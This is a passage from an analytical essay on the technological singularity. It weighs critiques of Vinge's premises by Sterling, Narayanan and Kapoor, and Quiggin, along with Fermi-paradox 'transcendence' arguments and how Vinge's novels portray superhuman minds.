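Bruce Sterling, also a science-fiction writer, had been ruder about the idea in a June 2004 talk at the Long Now Foundation, *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole* (Sterling, 2004). He said it was almost 2005, the first year of Vinge's window, and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had become much faster, but water networks had not. He said the singularity had "no business model" and that its believers had never defined "intelligence", which made it easy for them to arrive at infinite speed, as if dividing by zero. He compared it with the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses, which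 had each seemed about to change everything. LSD had since mostly disappeared, he said, and the bomb had become one of the world's many tools and problems.

Sterling also asked how a society could slow such a technology down if it decided to, and his answers were more useful than his joke about the business model, which has aged badly. Scientists could award a sort of Nobel Prize for giving up dangerous work. Commerce could strip research of its prestige and turn scientists into put-upon employees, though he thought this would still be dangerous. Or a singularity technology could destroy a few cities, after which a frightened world would accept a single government with intense surveillance and severe repression. He thought in 2004 that the enthusiasts would be easy to round up.

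Vinge's usual answer to such proposals was that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the technology first. That seems right about an honour system, but not about Sterling's world government, which has a working police force and no rival states. In Sterling's story, however, the repression starts only after the cities are gone, and a superhuman mind might not give people the chance to impose it. Politicians have started to ask for earlier action. In the same week as Wang's announcement, according to Common Dreams, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her call is still far from becoming law, let alone an agreement among rival states.

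### Institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI will transform the world over decades, about as fast as other great technologies have. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) contrasts this view with utopian and dystopian pictures of AI as something like a separate species. The word "normal" is misleading, because they also apply it to electricity and the internet. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that it does not mean mundane or predictable.

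Their argument depends on separating stages that people tend to run together. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, gives an example of each:

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| New methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Software personalised to an extreme degree |

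A laboratory can make rapid progress at the top of this table while little changes at the bottom. Electricity is the pair's favourite precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after firms had redesigned the factory floor around production lines, retrained people and reorganised the work, none of which a better motor could have done for them.

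There is also a gap between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Suppose an AI agent gets each step of a ten-step job right 90 per cent of the time. If errors are independent and it can't correct them, it gets 35 per cent of jobs right (0.9¹⁰). At 99 per cent a step, it gets 90 per cent right. An agent with the lower rate may do well in a demonstration, but a bank would not let it handle payments unattended. The list of essays and papers on Kapoor and Narayanan's site, AI as Normal Technology, includes work with Stephan Rabanser from February 2026 on measuring this gap. It also includes *AGI is not a milestone*, which denies that any threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

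So Narayanan and Kapoor aren't predicting that the models will disappoint. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, they wrote that readers this had nudged towards their view might not have understood it.

One reply is that an intelligence explosion could take place inside a few AI companies without waiting for hospitals and banks to adopt AI. Staff at these companies are the keenest users of AI and need nobody's permission to reorganise their own work. Narayanan disagrees, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes him as treating recursive self-improvement as another case of the usual lag between capability and use. The essay argues that progress in AI itself needs feedback from outside the laboratory, which comes slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, as the makers of self-driving cars found. This argument is much more convincing for cars than for mathematics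 or code, where a computer can check many of the answers in seconds. The need for outside feedback would probably delay a superhuman mind's effects on the world for longer than it would delay the mind itself.

The pair reject a fast takeoff, but they describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, so it does not answer the arguments for a fast takeoff point by point. Their critics have sometimes been no more thorough. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, which may well be right but has no bearing on whether the essay is correct.

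*Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over the next few decades towards systems that can substitute for people in much of what people do, and calls "normal" the wrong word for that. The post cautions that this reading may overstate his view. If the reading is correct, he disagrees with Vinge mainly about how long the transition will take and who will remain in charge, and much less about how far machines will eventually get.

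### The economy doesn't follow

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) accepted Moore's Law and asked how it would affect everything else. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Quiggin described two possible outcomes. Computers might go on doing mostly the same jobs, very fast and at almost no cost. Computing's contribution to growth would then shrink towards nothing, and the rest of the economy would carry on as before. Alternatively, digital methods might take over one activity after another, as they had with photography and music, and each activity would start to improve as fast as the computer industry.

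Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by one per cent. If this elasticity, e, is constant, the quantity is proportional to P⁻ᵉ, where P is the price, and spending, which is price times quantity, is proportional to P¹⁻ᵉ. Halving the price therefore multiplies spending by 2ᵉ⁻¹. Ten halvings, which take twenty years at Quiggin's rate, multiply it by 2¹⁰⁽ᵉ⁻¹⁾.

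| Elasticity (e) | Spending after one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1/32 |
| 0.9 | × 0.93 | × 1/2 |
| 1.0 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 1.07 | × 2 |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 32 |

If an economy of fixed size starts with 3 per cent of its spending on computing, that share would reach 96 per cent after twenty years with an elasticity of 1.5, or fall below a tenth of one per cent with an elasticity of 0.5. Only a value very close to one keeps the economy growing at its familiar rate of around 3 per cent a year, and economists call a result like this a knife-edge. The rows for 0.9 and 1.1 suggest that the result is less sensitive than the term implies, since an elasticity slightly off one takes decades to have a noticeable effect. Quiggin guessed in 2005 that the true figure was slightly greater than one.

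He also offered a reason why it might stay there. Many problems may resemble weather forecasting, where each equal step of improvement multiplies the computing needed. Exponentially cheaper computing would then produce only steady progress. Vinge's Murphy's Counterpoint describes the same relation, but Quiggin reached it by thinking about customers instead of programmers.

Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, used the delivery time of the book he was reviewing as evidence that fast computing can coexist with a slow economy. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring a book to his great-grandfather. A reader objected that the law was to blame, not technology, since a contract with a local publisher or a legal download would have got Quiggin the book much sooner. The objection is fair, but it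 hardly helps Kurzweil, because it means that contracts held up a book the Internet could have delivered in a minute.

Quiggin pointed to communications as an example of how fast progress could be. He estimated that technical progress there ran at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then at 70 per cent from about 1990. He cited the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, though that works out nearer 50 per cent a year if the broadband ran at one megabit a second. Either rate would invalidate most economic forecasts if it held across the economy for a few years. Unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, Quiggin wouldn't rule out such rapid growth, and he thought even a small probability of it was worth planning for.

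Quiggin thinks the argument fits the AI boom. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The following month, in a new introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) applied the elasticity to tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies sell their output. Tokens are getting massively cheaper and demand is growing fast, but he asks whether demand is growing fast enough to repay the companies building data centres. If AI transforms coding and mathematics but not most other work, society still gains, but investors lose most of their money and construction comes to a "shuddering halt". He found this outcome "a bit more plausible" than the alternative and added that no one can tell for sure.

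The weak point is the assumption that e stays constant. Demand for a given kind of computing may well run out, since a firm needs only so much payroll processing. But demand for a machine that can do any job a person can do would be different, and an elasticity estimated from decades of ordinary computing is of little use in predicting it. Quiggin more or less grants this when he writes that if super-intelligent agents become a reality, AI will take over the economy. His argument describes what cheap computation does until such agents exist, but it can't show that they won't exist.

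In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Robin Hanson notes that a tractor or a building has thousands of parts, and that even a spectacular improvement in one of them usually does little for the whole. Yet he reads economic history as a series of abrupt jumps in the growth rate that seemingly came without warning, and he thinks another may come soon. If he is right, decades of 3 per cent growth are poor evidence that growth will stay at that rate.

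### There is no edge to fall off

Some people expect enormous change but no singularity, partly because an exponential curve has no special point. If technology improves by 5 per cent a year, it improves by about 63 per cent in every decade. People at any date therefore look back on a flat past and ahead to a steep rise, and the curve seems to bend at their own present.

Some other curves do have a special point. If a quantity x grows at a rate equal to its own square, so that dx/dt = x², then x = 1/(T − t), which reaches infinity at the definite time T. A contributor to Hanson's 1998 collection, *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, remarked that "a simple resistive term" makes any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. He had in mind glitches, power failures and the anger of everyone left behind. With such a term added, so that dx/dt = x² − cx³, x climbs steeply,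 then slows down and settles at 1/c. That limit can still be very high. If x = 1 represents human ability and c is 0.001, the curve levels off at a thousand times human ability, which would still be a singularity in Vinge's sense, since he never meant a literal infinity.

The other reason is that people have failed to foresee great changes before. A farmer in 1700 could not have foreseen antibiotics, aircraft or the work of a software tester, and people of earlier ages could not have foreseen his world. If loss of foresight makes a singularity, humanity has been through several, and industrialisation was arguably the largest. Sterling expected many more singularities, all of them messy and on different schedules. He thought the people living after one wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything and would find most of their lives banal.

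Vinge had already conceded that the transition might have no sharp boundary. In his 2005 talk, he distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, in which the transition takes years and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. He would not have accepted the comparison with 1700, because people who failed to foresee the industrial world could still follow it as it came. Other people were building it, and the farmer's grandchildren learned to run the factories. In Vinge's singularity, people can neither foresee the changes nor follow them. Sterling's remark about banality doesn't meet this point. Life after the transition may be ordinary to the minds that live it, as opera is to singers, but other people would still understand it no better than a flatworm understands opera.

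### Which premise each position denies

Vinge's four premises were that (1) hardware keeps improving, (2) enough hardware leads to greater-than-human intelligence, (3) such intelligence speeds up progress, and (4) competition prevents anyone from stopping it.

| Position | What it denies | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Failed Dreams | Premise 2, because nobody can write the software; premise 1 then fails for lack of buyers | Premises 3 and 4 |
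| Stross | Premise 2 for artificial minds, because people have no use for a machine with a will | Premise 1 |
| Sterling | Premise 4, because a frightened enough society could stop it | Premise 1 for computers, though not for technology in general |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Premise 3, because institutions and real-world testing limit how fast ability changes anything | Premise 1, and rapid gains in what models can do |
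| Quiggin | That premise 2 follows from premise 1, because computing can become almost free without becoming able to do most work | Premise 3, if superhuman agents ever exist |
| No sharp edge | None of the four, only the conclusion that the human era ends in a break | All four premises, and possibly the date |

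## The view that a silent sky points to a near transcendence

In a 1995 interview with Wired, Kevin Kelly asked Vinge whether he saw any evidence that we are headed toward a singularity. Vinge answered that the singularity "may explain Fermi's paradox", the question of where all the other intelligent life is. He said there had been two theories for years: that civilizations exterminate themselves, and that they are so weird that nobody can interact with them. The second had come to seem much more plausible to him, because "I can see us becoming weird".

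This answer is odd because Kelly had asked for evidence, and Vinge offered something a singularity would explain, which counts as evidence only if the rival explanations are worse. Vinge also reasoned from humans to aliens rather than from aliens to humans, since noticing that people were changing made him readier to believe that aliens had changed. A moment earlier he had told Kelly that the singularity, if his ideas were true, would happen within 50 years, and he cited no astronomy for that date.

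Vinge returned to the comparison after publishing *The Children of the Sky*, a sequel to *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, he called the Fermi paradox, "in some ways", the "space-like analog of the Singularity". He added that people can't tell what this century will bring and know even less about space. He was explaining the Zones in those novels, regions of the Galaxy that each correspond to a different stage of the singularity, and he conceded that they rest on a magical assumption. He compared our ignorance of the future with our ignorance of space, but didn't claim that we can learn about one from the other.

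### Where "soon" comes in

To get from the silence to our own future takes an argument that Vinge never spelled out. It has four premises.

1. Civilizations like ours arise often, and many arose long before ours.
2. We can see none of them.
3. The best explanation is transcendence: each civilization, soon after it reaches our level, changes into a form that outsiders neither recognise nor detect.
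4. We are a typical case.

Conclusion: our own change is near.

Figures in *Fermi's Paradox*, by the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), support the first premise. He cites calculations that the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is 6.4 billion years old, about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. He puts the time needed to colonise the Galaxy at between one million and 100 million years, so a civilization with a typical head start could have done it many times over. These figures show that many planets are old, but no one knows how many of them ever produced a civilization.

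The fourth premise is what astronomers call Copernicanism, the assumption that our place in the universe is not special. If it holds, older civilizations show us, on average, what we will become. Ćirković calls this "mirroring", and it applies to any explanation of the silence. If civilizations regularly destroy themselves in nuclear wars, we are very likely to do the same. If they regularly become permanent dictatorships, our chances of avoiding one are negligible. For this reason, he says, Hanson and Bostrom have hoped that Earth is the only planet in the Galaxy with intelligent life.

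Ćirković sorts the proposed solutions by the assumption that each gives up.

| Answer to "Where is everybody?" | Ćirković's name for it | Assumption it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| They are here | Solipsist | That our observations show the world roughly as it is |
| They do not exist | Rare Earth | That we are typical |
| Something has kept them from coming or showing themselves | Neocatastrophic | That change is gradual |

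Ćirković classes transcendence under the third answer, because the change would be sudden and might look like a catastrophe from outside, as Vinge hinted in his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Transcendence is therefore consistent with our being typical, which the argument requires. He also thinks the idea is so vague that nobody can say with confidence whether it resolves the paradox.

The word "soon" in the third premise is much harder to justify. If a civilization needs at least a million years to fill the Galaxy, it could stay recognisably itself for 100,000 years and then transcend without ever having come near us. The absence of radio signals sets a tighter limit, but only for civilizations that broadcast loudly while somebody is listening. So the silence is some reason to think that civilizations change before they spread, but the claim that they do so "within a lifetime" needs other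 evidence.

The oldest version of the idea put humanity's transcendence far in the future. Universe Today quotes the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who wrote in 1932 that the inhabitants of older planets had reached a maturity we will reach "in millions of years". Ćirković credits him with the first printed discussion of the Fermi paradox and with its first solution, that older civilizations had evolved into a "superreason" with near-godly powers. His 1933 essay is closer to a different solution, in which aliens keep away from us. He suggested that they might visit when the time came, that our instruments were too weak to detect their signs, and that knowing about them might harm us.

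The futurist John Smart added the idea that transcendence comes soon. A mailing-list post, Pri5c0 (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarises the claim of his first paper on the subject: a civilization develops the technology to transcend, and does so, shortly after it develops the technology to contact others or expand outwards. We can't check this claim about the order in which inventions arrive by looking at an empty sky.

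### Twenty doublings

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, has tried to calculate how soon. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, assumes that a civilization's technological level, K, grows exponentially. Our instruments can detect it only between a lower level, K_min, where its signals are too weak, and an upper level, K_max, where it uses physics we don't know. The time it spends in between is

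τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min), where α = ln 2 / (doubling time).

This equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between K_min and K_max. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, between becoming detectable and becoming obsolete. *SETI's blind spot* (Garrett, 2026), a shorter follow-up, uses the same ratio.

| Doubling time | Garrett's example | Time in view |
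|---|---|---|
| 100 years | Before industry | about 2,000 years |
| 25 years | Late twentieth century | about 500 years |
| 5 years | Early AI era | about 100 years |
| 1 year | Civilization run by superhuman AI | about 20 years |

The guess that the ratio is a million hardly matters, because a ratio a billion times larger would raise the number of doublings only from 20 to 50. The result, which Garrett calls a "transcendence filter", depends almost entirely on the speed of progress.

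Earth offers a modest precedent. From about 1930 to 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters produced most of its radio output, including the narrowband signals that astronomers still mostly search for. Since then, billions of weak, broadband digital devices have become the main source. Astronomers on another planet who used our methods would already have trouble finding us.

But the doubling times in the table come from Earth too. Garrett takes the first two from an old estimate of how fast human knowledge grew, and the faster ones from progress in computing and AI. He assumes rapid change and shows that silence would follow. Citing the silence as proof of rapid change is therefore circular, unless one can also rule out the other explanations.

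A civilization can also disappear from view through a much smaller change than transcendence. Replacing television masts with optical fibre makes a planet harder to detect without making its inhabitants more intelligent.

Garrett lists several things that would keep a civilization detectable for longer, such as automatic beacons that outlive their builders, or a decision to stop developing. Waste heat is the most serious problem for his argument. He recommends searching for the heat of very large structures, because conservation of energy makes it detectable whatever technology produces it. If so, waste heat has no K_max, and a civilization that uses a great deal of energy never becomes undetectable. His formula can account for the lack of radio signals, but something else has to explain why we see no very large structures.

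### Turning inward

In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart explains the silence by proposing that advanced civilizations move into "inner space" instead of building outwards. He borrows a distinction from biology between evolution, which is mostly unpredictable, and development, which is predictable enough that identical twins end up with the same organs in the same places. Smart thinks the universe develops as well as evolves, and that part of its development is to guide every sufficiently advanced civilization inwards. Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, gives the full definition, in which civilizations move to ever denser, smaller and more efficient scales of space, time, energy and matter, and finally to "a black-hole-like destination".

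Working at small scales shortens communication delays. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres and about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so a mind spread over many stars would spend nearly all its time waiting for signals to travel between its parts. Centauri Dreams connects Smart's idea with a scale that the cosmologist John Barrow devised, which ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate, from objects their own size down through genes, molecules, atoms and elementary particles to the structure of space and time. A civilization that is advanced by this measure may have built nothing large enough to see from afar.

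Smart puts black holes last partly because he regards them as the best possible sources of energy and as excellent lenses. Clocks also run more slowly near a black hole, so a civilization waiting there would see the distant future arrive quickly and could meet all the others that had done the same. In an email to Universe Today, Smart denied that he expects civilizations to become godlike or to retreat into full virtual reality, though Mind Matters interpreted him that way in its 2020 headline, *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale*.

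Smart predicted to Universe Today that optical searches should turn up a "missing planets problem", and that we should detect stray emissions from planets stopping as their civilizations turn inward. His colleague Clément Vidal suggests examining black holes that are consuming stars. None of these is a sharp test yet. Astronomers have to find a signal before they can see it stop, and they need to know how many planets to expect before they can tell whether any are missing.

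Smart also expects exceptions. In the abstract that Mind Matters quotes, he calls civilizations that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures" and says they should be very rare among mature civilizations. He also allows for brief broadcasts and some subtle engineering by young ones. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with either silence or a few short-lived signals, but finding an old civilization that has spread widely through a galaxy would seriously undermine it.

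Smart's argument depends mostly on the analogy with development, which is its weakest part. Embryos develop reliably because they inherit genes that natural selection has tested over many generations. For the universe to develop in the same way, it would need ancestors. Smart appeals to the physicist Lee Smolin's idea that black holes are seeds of new universes, which would provide those ancestors, but that idea is also speculative. Smart later hedged more, writing in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) that advanced intelligence "may be" developmentally fated to take this path.

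### Cold computers at the rim

Ćirković and the computer theorist Robert Bradbury reached a similar picture with ordinary physics. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, assume that advanced civilizations are postbiological, meaning that machines have become the predominant intelligence, and that what they want most is to process information efficiently. Heat then becomes their main enemy. The number of bits that an ordinary computer can process with an amount of energy E, at absolute temperature T, is at most

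I = E / (k T ln 2),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If you halve the temperature, you double the computing. At about 3 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space, the limit is roughly 100 times higher than at room temperature.

Starlight keeps everything in the Galaxy warmer than that, but there is less of it further out. So the pair suggest that civilizations move their computers towards the Galaxy's rim, where they would also face fewer supernovae. But in the outermost regions, efficiency rises only with the square root of the distance from the centre, while the density of ordinary matter falls exponentially. By their formulas, a civilization 65,000 light years out that moved another 10,000 would gain about 7 per cent in efficiency and have nearly two-thirds less matter around it. They therefore expect civilizations to settle in a ring that is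 cold enough for efficient computing and still has enough matter to build with. Vinge had put his own advanced societies in much the same place in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, but he did not use the thermodynamic argument.

Such a civilization would resemble a city-state more than an empire. Ćirković and Bradbury point out that city-states have been far more common in human history than empires, and that searches for aliens have mostly assumed an empire. A compact civilization has little reason to spread across the Galaxy, or to talk to minds trillions of times less capable than its own. It might prefer to leave us alone, in case we stumble on a design it has missed.

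The last of their eight assumptions, which they call the most controversial, is that civilizations will maximise the efficiency of their computing whatever their biology or culture. They argue that a civilization devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want as much computing as they could get. That seems fair as far as it goes, but a civilization could want a lot of computing without caring enough about efficiency to relocate for it. The physics also doesn't determine when a civilization would move, which could be 50 years after its first computers or 50,000.

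A civilization that stays compact may still be detectable. In *The Temporal Singularity*, Spigler (2018) imagines civilizations of artificial minds running in simulations much faster than the outside world. At a millionfold speed-up, a reply from a star four light years away would take eight million years of their time, so they might well give up on colonizing the Galaxy. Yet Spigler expects their demand for power to grow from a planet's resources to a whole solar system's within decades, and he thinks our instruments should be able to detect even partial shells built around nearby stars. In a 2009 review, Ćirković likewise argues that infrared telescopes should find advanced civilizations unless they go to great lengths to hide.

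Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution*, suggests that minds with boundless memory and perfect communion with one another would not need a technological civilization. This would explain the lack of waste heat, but it is harder to explain how such minds could arise.

### Growth that has to stop

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett start from the same accelerating growth and end somewhere else. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, build on research into cities, where wages, patents, crime and energy use all rise faster than population. A simplified form of the growth equation is

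dN/dt = aNᵝ − bN,

where N is the population, a and b are constants, and the second term is the cost of upkeep. When β is greater than 1 (it is about 1.2 for some measures of modern cities), a growing population reaches infinity at a definite date, which makes this a finite-time singularity. No real city gets there. Either it runs out of resources and collapses, or an innovation resets the equation and it starts towards a new singularity.

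Each reset delays the next crisis by less time than the last one did. The interval between crises is roughly proportional to 1/Nᵝ⁻¹, so at a β of 1.2 it halves whenever the population grows 32-fold. Wong and Bartlett argue that the internet is turning the planet into one such city. Eventually the civilization needs innovations faster than anyone can produce them, and it burns out.

They calculate that if β is below 2, the intervals between resets add up to unlimited time, so a civilization that never missed a reset could in theory go on forever. Above 2, which they think might happen if exchanges between artificial agents come to dominate, the intervals add up to a finite time, which sets a hard deadline. The threshold of 2 holds if the population grows by a similar amount from one reset to the next. If it grows by a constant factor instead, the intervals shrink geometrically and there is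 a deadline for any β above 1, which makes their model grimmer than they present it.

A civilization can avoid collapse through what they call a homeostatic awakening, in which it recognizes the danger and deliberately gives up unlimited growth in favour of stability and well-being. They count the repair of the ozone layer, the reduction in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000, and the moratorium on whaling as small examples. Whether a civilization collapses or awakens, it never spreads across the Galaxy, so we see no one. The easiest civilizations to detect would be those close to burning out.

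Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that "there is no evidence yet" for the hypothesis beyond its roots in the laws of life on Earth, and that city-like growth may be peculiar to our planet. A published comment, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, objects that they underestimate the chance of continued growth with periods of reorganisation. Their model still poses a difficulty for the argument from silence, because if burnout replaces transcendence in the third premise, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that our own collapse, or our decision to stop growing, is near. Wong and Bartlett also mention that people might become so absorbed in virtual worlds that civilization turns inward without anyone having chosen it, an outcome fairly close to Smart's.

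### Starting from Earth

The argument is strongest when it starts, as Vinge did, with what is happening on Earth. If progress in computing already leads you to think that superhuman minds may well arrive here within a century or so, and if we are typical, you should expect the same of other civilizations, most of which are far older than ours. You should then expect few of them to look like twentieth-century Earth at any given moment. Someone who expects civilizations to keep growing and spreading as people have would predict a crowded sky. The sky isn't crowded, which is evidence for your view over that one, but not yet over the view that life is rare.

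Transcendence also requires less coincidence than mass suicide does. Nuclear war depends on politics, and there is no reason to expect politics to go the same way on every planet. The speed of light and the minimum energy needed to compute at a given temperature are the same everywhere, and they constrain every civilization that wants to think faster. A defender can therefore claim that civilizations turn inward because they face the same physical limits, without assuming that they all make the same mistake. This matters because a single civilization that kept expanding would undermine the explanation.

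Even then, the date remains uncertain. If powerful radio transmitters made Earth conspicuous in about 1930, Garrett's 100-year window closes around 2030, the last year of Vinge's range, and his 500-year window closes around 2430. The longer window would leave five times as many civilizations in view at once, so the silence somewhat favours the earlier date. But if the Galaxy had only a few civilizations to begin with, we would expect to see none in either case.

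## How fiction tells stories about minds it cannot describe

Vinge's first idea for a story was about a person whom a computer had made more intelligent than everyone else. According to a blog essay, *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), his younger sister persuaded him to write about a chimpanzee instead, which became the hero of "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge later went back to the superhuman person and sent that story to John W. Campbell, the influential editor of *Analog*, who rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

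Campbell had written about the subject himself in "The Last Evolution", but he objected that no human author could know what such a person would think. Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!* describes the chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, as surgically altered, with human-equivalent intelligence and a wireless link in his brain. Norman avoids Campbell's problem because he rises from an animal's intelligence to ours, which Vinge could describe. A person who rose as far again from our level would have a mind unlike any that the author or reader has experienced.

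Authors can partly get round this because they can spend a month working out a plan that a character thinks of in a second, and they know how the plot ends. This lets them convincingly portray weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs much faster, but it doesn't help them portray a mind that is qualitatively better than ours.

By 1993 Vinge thought the difficulty had spread from one character to the whole genre. In *Technological singularity*, he wrote that writers of hard science fiction, who try to keep their stories consistent with known science, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once put their wildest inventions millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now led to something unknowable quite soon, and even an empire confined to our own solar system seemed to need posthuman inhabitants. Damien Broderick, an Australian novelist and critic who calls the singularity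 "the Spike", asked more broadly what becomes of humanist fiction if there is no human history left for it to model (Broderick, 2012).

Vinge added in 2003 that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or "keeping them at a safe distance from our plots". Each trick commits the author to some view of how the transition happens and who escapes it.

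### Skipping over it

In the 1993 paper, Vinge remarked that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty. He had already set a novel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), fifty million years after them. Its characters use "bobbles", impenetrable mirrored spheres inside which time stops. Jo Walton explains in Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) that people had been using bobbles for many purposes when everybody outside them disappeared. The people inside came out to find the Earth almost empty, and some of them have formed a settlement that uses bobbles to travel forward through time and collect the others.

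The survivors call the disappearance the Extinction and argue about what caused it. The *Introduction* to *Singularities*, a 2013 study of technology and science fiction, lists their theories as alien invasion, ecological collapse, and nuclear war. One character rejects the word "Extinction" and offers an extrapolation instead.

1. Almost every measure of progress grew exponentially during the last two thousand years of civilization.
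2. From the nineteenth century on, people extended these trends and got results that seemed absurd, such as vehicles faster than sound and men on the Moon. The results came true.
3. By 2200, people could increase human intelligence, which is the basis of all progress.
4. By the middle of that century, they could probably achieve any goal that anyone could state objectively and without contradiction.
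5. Fifty years later, people would still have had goals, but not ones we could understand.

The character concludes that humanity went through a singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

The speech works better as drama than as argument. The speaker counts the extrapolations that came true and leaves out the others. Vehicles are one of the examples, yet airliners fly no faster now than in the 1960s. The fourth step also doesn't follow, because a goal can be logically consistent and still physically impossible.

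Critics disagree about how far Vinge endorses the speech. The *Introduction* treats it as the only explanation left once the others have failed. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* attributes the theory to two astronauts, Della Lu and Tunç Blumenthal, and says that Vinge seems to favour it but never says so outright. The second reading suits the book better, because everyone still alive was in stasis inside a bobble when the others vanished, so no one in the book can know what happened. The best evidence comes from the people who entered their bobbles last. The blog essay mentions one group, slightly more intelligent than ordinary humans, that was extracting antimatter from the Sun and building a time machine in the early twenty-third century. Another group, only two years later, found such projects boring. Vinge can thus show that progress was accelerating without having to describe where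 it led.

He also gives the reader a mystery that somebody can solve. While the settlement jumps forward, someone leaves a woman named Marta outside the bobble, and she lives alone on the empty Earth until she dies of old age. The detective, Wil Brierson, is an ordinary policeman whose reputation comes from novels his son wrote about him after a criminal bobbled him. Marta's diary is the key to identifying her murderer. Brierson can solve this crime because the murderer had a human motive and the victim left a record, but he has neither to work from in explaining the disappearance of everyone else.

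The trick works only if the superhuman minds leave quickly and completely and don't want the planet. If they had stayed, or had taken the Earth apart for its materials, Brierson would have nowhere to investigate. Vinge also had to explain why the singularity came in the twenty-third century, when he was predicting it for the early twenty-first. In the book's predecessor, *The Peace War*, a catastrophe has set civilization back. Vinge had described this kind of delaying disaster in *Omni*, and in a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke he still counted it among the obvious "work-arounds".

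### Turning time into space

In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge solves the problem by dividing the Galaxy into zones whose physical laws determine how intelligent anything there can be.

| Zone | Where it lies | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Hardly any intelligence |
| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human-level minds, but no travel faster than light |
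| Beyond | Further out again | Faster-than-light travel and very clever automation |
| Transcend | The outer edge | Superhuman minds, which people call Powers |

In this future history, the singularity separates neighbours who can send each other messages, rather than separating earlier people from later ones as it usually does. A ship that flies outwards gets better computers as it goes, and a ship that flies too far inwards can lose its engines and much of its intelligence. The zones, which Vinge called "a very tunable restriction on progress", let him write the interstellar adventure that he thought realistic extrapolation had ruled out.

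The plot begins when human researchers at the lower edge of the Transcend open an ancient archive and wake the Blight, a hostile superhuman mind. A ship carrying the one thing that may stop it escapes to a medieval world near the bottom of the Beyond, and a librarian named Ravna sets out to find the ship. Nearly all the action takes place among people and aliens readers can follow, while the Powers appear in messages, rumours and occasional conversations.

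Vinge told Gizmodo that the Blight is a "bottom feeder" rather than a high-performance superhuman being. It is one of the few Powers that try to make a living at the boundary of the Transcend. He said that some beings in the Transcend resemble superintelligent plants, and a first-rate Power would have no reason to bother with humans. The plot therefore needs a lesser Power, whose wants are close enough to human affairs to make it a villain.

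Vinge also paraphrased a conversation in which humans ask another Power for help. The Power compares itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants. It could do something, but it doesn't want a gunfight with the neighbour, so the humans will have to put up with him. This explanation is easy to understand, but the humans can't tell whether it is the Power's actual reason or a version simplified for them. That uncertainty lets Vinge write dialogue readers can follow for a mind he considers incomprehensible.

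Vinge's boldest attempt to show an unfamiliar kind of mind is the Tines, the doglike natives of the medieval world, who are at the bottom of the scale. A single Tine is not very bright, but a pack of several forms one person by exchanging thoughts as high-pitched sound. When a member dies, the pack can take in another and become a somewhat different person. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to merge, divide and change size in much this way, and he could dramatise this with the Tines, who are no cleverer than we are. He told Gizmodo that they offer a way of looking at self-awareness and mortality.

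The same map also allows for a civilization that never reaches the singularity. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place in the Slow Zone, among people who don't know that the zones exist. They have learned from long experience that machines don't wake up, but only readers of the earlier novel know that the zones are the reason. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), Vinge placed the novel thousands of years after hardware and software have reached equilibrium, when programmers can choose between digging up old code and reinventing the wheel.

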